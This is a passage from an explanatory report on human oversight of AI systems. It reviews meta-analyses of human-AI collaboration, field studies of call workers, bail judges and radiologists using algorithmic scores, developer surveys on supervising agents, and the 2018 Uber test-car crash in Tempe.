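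Laboratory research supports the training part of this idea. In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues reported that several attempts to stop people missing rare targets had failed, but short practice periods worked. During these periods, targets were common and people learned after each trial whether they had been right. They still reported more of the rare targets after the feedback stopped. The coding experiment also gives some support, since participants fixed more silent defects after seeing their results, although practice may explain part of that improvement.

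This training works mainly by making people readier to report a target, so false alarms are likely to rise too. Airport staff can usually resolve a false alarm by searching a bag by hand for a few minutes, but a benefits office has no equally quick check. In the invented example of the caseworker, caution lowered the correction rate from 40 to 20 per cent and the false override rate from 2 to 0.4 per cent. If training reversed both changes and the system was wrong on 20 claims in 1,000, the caseworker would correct about four more of its errors but wrongly override about 16 more of its correct decisions. The office would catch more planted errors but make about 12 more wrong decisions overall.

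The office can reduce this danger by also planting correct scores and telling caseworkers when they have wrongly overridden one. If it reports only missed errors, caseworkers learn from every message to be more suspicious. The tests would add little time, since three claims a day at four minutes each would take 12 minutes, plus the work of preparing them. Caseworkers may also learn mainly about the particular errors the office has planted, so it should keep some kinds out of the training and use them only to measure performance.

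### What an effective overseer needs

Every remedy so far assumes a reviewer who is able and willing to use it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. An exhausted overseer, for example, may lack that control.

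Gaube and colleagues propose a similar list but pay more attention to the workplace. Their list covers the overseer's skills and motivation, the quality of the interface and warnings, and what the organisation provides, including time, resources and clear responsibilities. Both lists are proposals. Sterz's conditions would also be hard to disprove as a set, because any missed error could count as evidence that the overseer did not know enough. But researchers can test whether changing one condition improves review.

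Of the ways to make review work better, trials have most directly tested giving reviewers access to evidence. Highlighting the route reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes, but in Bansal's study, explanations gave no benefit beyond that of displaying the AI's confidence. Gaube and colleagues suggest that effective oversight may require both explanations and information about uncertainty. The people judging beer reviews in Bansal's study needed only information about uncertainty to outperform the AI, though this was a task that most adults understand.

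Experiments have also tried to change how motivated people are, mainly with money. In one of the maze studies, with 114 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that a larger reward for right answers reduced overreliance. The 10-cent incentives in the film experiments helped only a little, and the attempt to make airline pilots feel accountable had no significant effect. None of these experiments tested what happens when a caseworker's promotion depends on the quality of their reviews.

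Dull work may also reduce reviewers' motivation. Faas and colleagues ran four small workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's known weaknesses, examine borderline grades, or concentrate on answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark. Choosing easy, enjoyable answers might keep reviewers interested, but it could leave the hardest answers unchecked. The workshops produced ideas for better interfaces but did not measure how many grading errors people corrected.

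The evidence on giving reviewers more time is less direct. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found complacency when several tasks competed for a person's attention, which is a good reason to give reviewers fewer things to do at once. But none of the trials of remedies described here compared groups given different amounts of time for each case, so an office can't tell whether longer reviews would catch enough errors to justify hiring more people.

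Reviewers' power to act has been tested the least. Participants in these trials could change the AI's answer freely, so the trials didn't test workplaces where that takes courage or paperwork. The benefits office could do so by requiring a randomly chosen group of caseworkers to get a supervisor's signature before departing from the score, and comparing them with the rest. The requirement would probably reduce both corrections of wrong scores and overrides of right ones, and whether it did more harm than good would depend on how often the score was wrong.

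## What the pooled experiments show

Individual trials differ so much in their tasks, systems and participants that an office could find one to support almost any arrangement. The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) statistically combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

The first search found 5,126 papers, and 74 met the criteria for inclusion. Each paper had to report how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. Many experiments tested several versions of a task or system, so the 74 papers gave 370 comparisons, called effect sizes.

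The experiments measured performance in different ways, such as accuracy or the quality of a text. Hedges' g puts these results on one scale:

g ≈ (average for people with AI − average for the baseline) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. The full formula for g also includes a small correction that keeps it from coming out too high in small samples. By convention, a g of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A g can't be converted into a number of errors without knowing the standard deviation. A gain of 4 percentage points is a g of 0.5 if the standard deviation is 8 points, but 0.25 if it is 16.

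### Two results that seem to conflict

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), which is called augmentation. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07), so on average there was no synergy.

Both can be true because the baselines differ. In one of the experiments, people had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. The AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but together they were still 4 points less accurate than the AI alone.

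*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports this experiment, in which online workers, about 25 in each group, judged 30 reviews each. The AI was simulated, and the researchers told participants that it was 90 per cent accurate. One group also saw warnings about the kinds of review it handled badly, such as very short ones. The 69 per cent appears to come from this group, because its reported advantage over unaided people centres on 14 points. People who saw the AI's answers without warnings did not do significantly better than people working alone.

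Accuracy fell from 73 to 69 per cent, so participants must have changed at least 6 per cent of the AI's right answers to wrong ones. This false override rate was 6 per cent if they corrected none of the AI's mistakes, and about 20 per cent if they corrected 40 per cent of them.

### Choosing the baseline

The benefits office could face three decisions about its fraud score, and each requires a different comparison. The table shows the average result from the 2024 meta-analysis for each comparison.

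| Decision | Compare caseworkers using the score with | Average g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to give caseworkers the score | Caseworkers without the score | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Whether to add caseworkers to an automated system | The score alone | 0.30 (−0.03 to 0.62) |
| Which arrangement to choose, if all are open | Whichever does better alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |

The second row is the relevant one for judging whether human review reduces an AI system's errors. Its average is positive, but the interval includes zero. In the decision tasks that measured accuracy, people with AI did better than the AI alone in 165 of 315 comparisons (52 per cent).

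A supplier might show the office a study in which caseworkers made fewer mistakes with the score than without it. That result would be a good reason to buy the score, but it wouldn't show that caseworkers catch the score's mistakes. They could have improved just by following a system more accurate than they were.

Vaccaro and colleagues note that comparing people who use AI with people working alone is useful where the law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. An office in that position needs to know whether its staff do better with the AI's score than without it. Legislators deciding whether to require a reviewer still need the comparison with the AI alone to tell whether the requirement would prevent errors or add them.

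### Which combinations did better

The results differed most by whether the AI or people performed better alone. When the AI was stronger (249 effect sizes), adding people made its results worse (g = −0.53). When people were stronger, adding them improved on the AI's results (g = 2.20), and the combination also showed synergy by outperforming people alone (g = 0.46).

This is roughly what the break-even calculation predicts, since a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest another reason, that people who are better at a task may also be better at judging when to trust the AI. Cabrera's team used the same design for identifying birds in photographs. The AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 81 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, people must have corrected at least 62 per cent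 of the AI's mistakes, even if they spoiled none of its right answers.

Many organisations buy an AI system because it is more accurate than their staff, but reviewers in these experiments did worst when the AI was more accurate than they were. However, participants usually judged the same material as the AI, whereas a caseworker can also gather more information, for example by phoning an employer.

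The results also depended on the kind of task. On decisions, where people chose among options or gave a number, combinations did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = 0.27). On creation tasks, such as writing text or making an image, they did better (g = 0.19). The second figure comes from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. In the benefits office, good results from drafting letters would be weak evidence about refusing claims, because drafting is a creation task and refusing a claim is a decision.

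Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to synergy. The average g was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to give both subjects less attention. That seems premature, because an average effect near zero can combine tasks on which explanations help, as they did in the largest mazes, with tasks on which they mislead.

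The researchers were more hopeful about dividing the work, although only three experiments divided it in advance. In one, an AI estimated how well it and a person would each classify an image, kept the images on which its own estimate was higher and sent the rest to the person. Together they were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the AI alone and 67 per cent for people alone. In another, people who edited an AI's summaries produced worse ones than people who wrote their own.

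### Did participants have a chance to learn?

A caseworker who never finds out which scores were wrong has little chance to learn when to distrust them. In their reanalysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (2026, first posted December 2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues argue that most of the pooled experiments put participants in this position.

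Two researchers independently read each of the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and did not search for new studies. They recorded features that might help people learn, such as practice trials and outcome feedback (showing the right answer after a case). Only 10 of the studies gave outcome feedback, and they supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes. In the typical study, participants completed 30 trials in a single session, without practice or feedback.

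The table shows their estimates of synergy. The ranges are 95 per cent credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95 per cent probability if the statistical model is right.

| Experiments | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| With AI explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Across all the experiments, there is tentative evidence that synergy is higher when participants receive feedback. The evidence is stronger for experiments with explanations, where the estimated difference is 0.60 (0 to 0.94). Feedback made no clear difference without explanations. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. This could also explain why explanations appeared to have no effect in the original analysis, where most participants received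 no feedback. But only 24 effect sizes involve both feedback and explanations.

None of the 74 studies randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The studies with feedback therefore differed from the rest in other ways, any of which could have produced the higher synergy. For example, at least 36 of the 98 effect sizes with feedback came from Bansal's study, which deliberately used cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. When people and the AI are about equally accurate, each has more chance to correct the other, with or without feedback.

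Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis, adding the original study's other variables one at a time, and feedback was still associated with higher synergy. That makes some alternative explanations less likely, but it can't rule out several differences acting together or one that nobody recorded. They acknowledge that only experiments that vary feedback directly can establish its effect. The benefits office could run one by giving all its caseworkers the same set of past claims and telling a randomly chosen half of them the right answer after each claim.

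In three studies with data on individual trials, participants learned to follow a better-performing AI more closely when they had informative signals about its performance. This could raise accuracy because people override fewer of the AI's correct answers, even if they correct no more of its wrong ones.

Outside the laboratory, feedback is often late or missing, so the benefits office would have to supply it, for example through planted claims.

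### Newer meta-analyses

Much of the 2024 analysis concerned systems simpler than today's chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments on generative AI only, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). The earlier analysis had found some signs of progress on this second measure, called synergy, which rose from an average of −0.56 for studies published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from the first half of 2023. The new result gives no sign that this progress continued with generative AI, though the tasks and the rules for including studies also changed.

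The new analysis didn't require papers to test the AI alone, and only 171 of its 1,955 effect sizes, about 9 per cent, came from experiments that can show whether the AI would have done better by itself. Removing eight outliers from the 54 experiments shrinks the −0.35 to −0.20, which is still statistically significant.

Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. But when the AI performs better than people, anything that persuades them to follow it more often will produce such a gain, even if they become worse at noticing its mistakes. Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results compared with both people alone and AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call these findings exploratory because they tested many features without adjusting for the number of tests.

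AI agents built on OpenAI's models searched the literature, selected the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude also checked samples of 30, and agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions made from abstracts and 83 per cent of those made from full papers. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers say their own checks were too small to be a formal test of reliability, and they warn that models from different companies may make similar errors.

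Clinical studies have found similar results. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians using a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone, though they call the evidence preliminary. HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* summarises an analysis of 52 clinical studies, which found that AI helped clinicians but the pair rarely achieved full complementarity. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Clinicians also gained more when they saw the AI's output alongside the case than when they judged the case first. This is another reason to doubt that deciding first always helps.

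### What the averages leave out

All 370 effect sizes in the 2024 analysis came from laboratory or online settings where participants did one task at a time. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency when several tasks compete for attention, so reviewers in a busy office could do worse than these participants. Participants ranged from doctors to students and online workers, and average synergy was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts. Only two effect sizes involved a system that acted unless the person vetoed it, so the analysis offers almost no evidence about a human on the loop.

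The averages also give little information about rare, severe errors. One reviewer of the 2024 paper objected that organisations keep people in high-stakes work because they worry about unusual cases, which average performance doesn't capture (Nature Human Behaviour, *Peer Review Information*).

The authors agreed that people may be worth including if they reduce such errors, and proposed measures that weight each error by its cost. They also suggested comparing the combination with people alone in high-stakes settings. But that comparison can't show whether a person catches the AI's rare mistakes, and people tend to miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. The objection is therefore a good reason to measure how reviewers handle severe errors, but it is not evidence that they catch them. Experiments this short are unlikely to provide that evidence, because if a system makes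 one severe error in 1,000 cases, a participant who sees 30 typical cases has about a 3 per cent chance of seeing one.

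## Studies of systems in use

Participants in an experiment may see a few dozen cases, while call workers, judges and radiologists see thousands, and their mistakes may harm someone. Studies of people at work are more realistic, but researchers have less control. They rarely choose which outputs are wrong, and often nobody ever learns the right answer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, notes that most work on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks, and that research on how people oversee AI in real settings has only begun. There is therefore little evidence, but some of it is very informative.

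### Call workers with faulty risk scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016 they have used a tool that turns county records about the family into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool predicts a high enough risk that a child will have to leave home, it also labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". A worker can still decide against an investigation if a supervisor approves.

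Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the tool's database queries had been wrongly returning zeros for some facts about families. Some of the scores on workers' screens had therefore been wrong, usually by a little but sometimes by a lot. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores workers should have seen and compared them with what the workers did. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from 2015 to 2017 and excluded cases in which workers had no choice, such as those the law required the county to investigate.

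It would be unethical to show call workers false scores about real children to see how they react. The fault did this by accident, creating a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that puts similar cases under different conditions. Suppose two families both have an on-screen score of 12, but one should have had 17. A worker who simply follows the score will treat them alike.

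When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60 per cent of the families with understated scores for investigation, compared with around 30 per cent of the others. Among families who should have had the mandatory label, workers chose to investigate about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the tool had understated the risk by more than 12 points. The workers had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct history when the tool was reading zeros.

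Workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 57 per cent of the families who had the mandatory label by mistake, compared with 66 per cent of all families with the label. Below the highest band of scores, there was little sign that they noticed overstated risks. This is worrying for the benefits office, because an honest claimant gets into trouble when a score is too high.

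The 43 per cent only approximates a correction rate, because a "wrong" label here is one that the tool would not have given with the right data, and even then it can misjudge a family. A worker who rejected a correct label may also have had a good reason, such as a recent investigation that had found nothing.

The results of investigations give a better idea of how good the call workers' decisions were. When call workers request an investigation, a social worker visits the family and decides whether to open a case. Among investigated families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, social workers opened cases for more than half of those whose scores were too low and for 15 per cent of the others. The call workers seem to have picked out families who needed help. We can't check their decisions to turn families away in the same way, because nobody visited those families.

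The recalculated scores may also make the workers look better than they were. Records change as a case goes on, for example when a different adult turns out to be the suspected abuser. If an investigation added facts that raised a family's recalculated score, the original score would look too low because a worker had asked for the investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores less than the fault did, but the changes could still explain part of the pattern.

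The workers did take the tool into account. They investigated about 45 per cent of referrals before and after it was introduced, but they chose different families. Among families the tool would rate as needing a mandatory investigation, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent. The study is good evidence that trained people can use a score and still recognise some of its mistakes. It doesn't show whether the workers made fewer mistakes overall than the tool would have made alone, because the researchers did not count how often workers overruled correct scores.

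### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States with an algorithm alone. The judges decided whether to release or detain defendants before trial. The algorithm scored the risk that each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommended release or detention. In 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020, the judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain.

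To assess whether these overrides were wise, the researchers had to deal with missing data. Courts learn whether a released defendant stays out of trouble, but if a judge jails someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns what that person would have done. Released defendants are also unrepresentative of all defendants, because judges chose them.

The researchers got round this by comparing judges. The court's rota assigned judges largely by chance among people arrested at the same time, so the judges saw similar mixes of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, and their results come close to showing what happens when the whole low-scoring group goes free. For each of several score limits, the researchers plotted the share of defendants each judge released against the share of those released who missed court or were arrested. They then drew a line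 through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent. They estimated that 13.8 per cent of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended for release would miss court or be arrested if all of them went free. If the court released every defendant, the figure would be 14.7 per cent.

They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. A judge who released 83 of every 100 defendants, for instance, was compared with an algorithm that released the 83 with the lowest scores. Any difference therefore came from whom the judge released rather than how many.

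In this court, the judges' review added errors on average. Of the defendants they released, 15.9 per cent missed court or were arrested, which is 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. It is also higher than the estimated rate if everybody had been released. An estimated 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and an estimated 69 per cent did worse than they would have done by choosing at random, although the margin of error on the second figure runs from about 41 to 97 per cent.

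The remaining 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm, and luck does not seem to explain the differences between judges. Each judge's performance in the earlier half of their cases predicted their performance in the later half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, so override rates would not have identified them. Years of experience did not predict performance either, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

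Some judges may have had aims that the algorithm did not account for. By law, they were supposed to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests, but they may have cared much more about violence than about a missed hearing. Angelova and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with violent arrests alone, and again with each kind of misconduct weighted by its cost to society. In the weighted version, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. At least 87 per cent still did worse when the analysis relied less on the extended lines.

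The comparison depends on an estimate, since the algorithm never decided cases by itself. An arrest also isn't proof of a crime, and a city with a worse algorithm or better-informed judges might get the opposite result. But the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that experienced officials who are free to override a score will generally improve on it. It also counts against banning all overrides, because a ban would also stop the judges who were good at them.

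### Breast screening with fewer second readings

A person considered every case in the bail court and on the hotline, but a screening programme can use AI to decide how much human attention each case gets. Sweden's screening programme normally has two radiologists read each mammogram, and the MASAI trial tested whether AI could make many of the second readings unnecessary. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual double reading or to screening with AI.

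In the AI group, the system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, so at least one person still read every mammogram. Lund University (2026) explains that the system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

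In early results, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent and AI-supported screening found 29 per cent more cancers without an increase in false positives, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. Finding more cancers does not show that a programme misses fewer dangerous ones, so the researchers later counted interval cancers, which are missed by screening and diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the count in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

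| | Screening with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. Several news reports said that AI had cut these cancers by 12 per cent, which is a firmer claim than the trial can support. The researchers had set out to show that screening with AI was no more than 20 per cent worse on this measure, and they did. The improvement in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance.

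The rates imply that screening found about 339 cancers with AI and 263 without, a difference of 76, while the groups differed by only about 11 interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would probably not have been found before the next screening. Finding them early may have saved some women from more serious disease, but it may also have led others to be treated for tumours that would never have harmed them. These results can't show how many women had each outcome.

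MASAI is strong evidence in favour of hospitals replacing most second readings with AI. It is much less informative about how well radiologists correct the AI, because no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone. The radiologists may have caught many of the AI's mistakes or hardly any. Wrong suggestions misled even very experienced readers in Dratsch's laboratory experiment, and they could have done the same in MASAI. If they did, the benefit of the AI's good suggestions outweighed the harm.

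The trial could also have made radiologists less vigilant, because the mammograms scored 1 to 9 presumably contained few cancers, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Any such loss of vigilance evidently did not make the programme as a whole worse. The equivalent for the benefits office would be to keep one caseworker on every claim and use the score to decide which claims also need a second.

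### Colonoscopy when the AI is off

Someone who uses AI every day may become worse at working without it, as Bainbridge feared for plant operators. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. As part of a wider trial, the system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

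The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those performed without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

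Other measures changed less. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, was almost identical in the two periods, and doctors found six cancers before and eight after. Advanced adenomas and cancers were rare, so the study could have missed a moderate change in either.

A before-and-after comparison alone cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. The later patients were slightly younger and included more men. The association with AI remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary on the study, argues that other differences between the patients probably remain. She points out that it is unclear whether all the later patients had been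 randomly assigned to examinations without AI. The researchers also did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths, and doctors find fewer when they hurry. A comparison with centres that did not introduce AI would have shown whether detection fell there as well.

Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but looked less carefully on days without AI, or carried over a habit from days with it. Zhou mentions an eye-tracking study in which people's gaze travelled a shorter distance when an AI system was marking growths. Habits of attention could plausibly change within three months, but it would be surprising if doctors with decades of practice forgot what an adenoma looks like. If attention is the cause, a reminder or a few weeks without AI might restore the old detection rate, but nobody has tested this at these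 centres.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, however, describes the study as a reassuring sign that doctors who use such systems learn from them over time. Because the evidence is mixed, loss of skill is a reasonable worry but not an established fact.

If doctors' unaided detection falls after they start using AI, trials that compare AI with unaided doctors could overstate its benefit. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients with AI and 36.7 per cent without. Suppose a doctor finds adenomas in 35 per cent of patients before ever using AI and, after a few months of using it, in 38 per cent with AI and 30 per cent without. A trial at that point would report a gain of 8 points, but only 3 of those would be an improvement on the doctor's original rate, and the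 other 5 would come from the decline in unaided detection. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility, but Zhou says it is difficult to support without looking closely at how each trial was run.

The Polish study did not measure how well doctors review the AI's output. That would have required counting the growths the AI failed to mark and how many of them the doctors found while it was switched on. Doctors who find fewer growths without the AI may well also find fewer of the ones it misses, but this is an inference from the study's result.

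### How developers say people oversee agents

AI agents have been in use for a much shorter time, and most of what is known about the people who review their work comes from the companies that build and use them. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). They focused on 86 systems that were in use or being tested with real users. All the figures come from developers describing their own systems, which the researchers did not audit.

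Of 60 agent systems, 68 per cent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 per cent took fewer than five. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 had set the sequence of tasks in advance instead of letting the agent plan freely. Some agents could only read data. One investigated faults in a company's software and wrote reports for engineers, but it could not change the software.

Frequent stops could let a reviewer catch mistakes early. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the gap between an error and its visible result was typically about two-thirds of the run's length. Something in the system flagged a problem in 31 per cent of runs, but no response removed the error. A person who read the work after ten steps might do better, but a developer's count of steps doesn't show whether the person examined the work or just pressed "continue".

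People were also the main judges of whether agents got things right. Developers of 74 per cent of systems said they relied on experts, operators or users to check outputs, and 52 per cent said they used another AI model as a judge. Only 31 developers answered this question, and they were not a random sample, because Pan and colleagues recruited largely through professional networks and events for people who build agents. Even with a random sample of 31, the true share relying on people could be anywhere from about 57 to 86 per cent.

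Measuring accuracy by reviewers' decisions hides the mistakes they miss, as does a log of overrides. If an agent makes 20 mistakes in 100 decisions and the caseworker corrects 8, an office that counts every approval as a success will record the agent as 92 per cent accurate, when its true accuracy is 80 per cent.

A set of test cases with known answers would expose this, but 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had none. Those 15 relied on users' feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions. Two teams had a better arrangement than most, in which a model scored the agent's outputs, experts received those with low scores, and people checked a random sample of those with high scores. Checking that sample can reveal confident mistakes.

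People's reports of their own checking can be unreliable. Mosier's airline pilots, for example, remembered cues that had never appeared. A developer who says that experts verify every output may be describing the company's rule rather than what the experts do, and the experts might describe the rule too. The survey shows that, in 2025, many developers who responded had built their systems around human review, but it provides no evidence of how many errors the reviewers caught.

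### Information, time, feedback and authority

The call workers and the bail judges both had an algorithm's score and could disagree with it, but the call workers seem to have used that discretion much better. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers evaluated them, since only the judges were compared with the algorithm alone. The two groups also worked under different conditions.

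The call workers' most obvious advantage was that the fault had not affected the call or the county's records. The judges usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing. The hearing generally lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link, and the judge typically asked no questions.

The judges' reports included facts that the algorithm ignored, such as signs of mental illness or details of the charge. To see whether judges used such facts well, Angelova and colleagues built a model of their decisions using only the information the algorithm had. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, so whatever else they considered seems to have helped. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their decisions, which suggests that the extra information mostly made their decisions worse.

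In the researchers' survey, the weaker judges reported giving more weight to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. Judges may not know or admit what sways them, but court records are consistent with their answers. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) reports that after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, weaker judges released fewer defendants in later, unrelated cases, while better judges did not. Additional information therefore seems to help only reviewers who can tell what is relevant.

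Time is plausibly part of the explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention that call workers had time to inspect the records, but they did not measure how long workers spent on each call or compare busy shifts with quiet ones. The MASAI researchers also did not test whether radiologists used the time they saved to examine difficult mammograms more closely.

Feedback was poor in both settings. A judge who jails a harmless defendant never finds out, and a call worker who turns away a family in danger may learn of it only if someone calls again. This could be why longer experience did not make judges better. Feedback on AI agents' work varies a great deal. A programmer can run tests on an agent's code within minutes, but Pan and colleagues interviewed a team that had built an agent for insurance approvals and learned of its mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays for patients.

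People with the authority to override a system can correct its errors or introduce new ones. The call workers declined to investigate about a third of the families labelled for mandatory investigation, although each refusal needed a supervisor's approval. The judges needed no approval to override, and most of them used this discretion poorly.

Reviewers with the formal authority to overrule a system may also not feel safe doing so. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. When the recommendation was lenient, lenient decisions in borderline cases rose by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright suggests that the recommendation protects judges from blame if a released defendant goes on to offend. The same incentive could discourage a caseworker from paying a claim with a high fraud score,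 because the file would show that the caseworker ignored a warning if the claim proved fraudulent.

None of these studies varied information, time, feedback or authority while keeping everything else the same, so the role of these factors in good review remains a hypothesis. Skill may matter as much as any of them. Allegheny's call workers had learned to read the county's records before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after its introduction would do as well. The benefits office could test this by giving cases with the same planted errors to caseworkers who joined before the score was introduced and to those who have never worked without it.

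## Accidents and failures in which a person was supposed to check

After a death or a public scandal, investigators can often get evidence that researchers can't, such as phone records, internal emails and video of the reviewer at work. Their findings can show in detail what information, time and authority the reviewer had when the check failed.

### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to supervise the car, was in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

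Vasquez was a human on the loop. Uber required operators to watch the road and the system, keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency, which they could do instantly by steering or braking. She had completed three weeks of training, including practice with dummies that simulated jaywalking pedestrians, and had supervised the car on this route 73 times.

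| Seconds before impact | The driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, but holds back braking for one second and gives no alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
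| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator steers | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

Each time the system changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise have made the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the operator was the only safeguard, and nothing alerted her to the danger.

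Volvo, which made the car, had fitted it with collision warning and automatic braking. Uber switched these off whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three.

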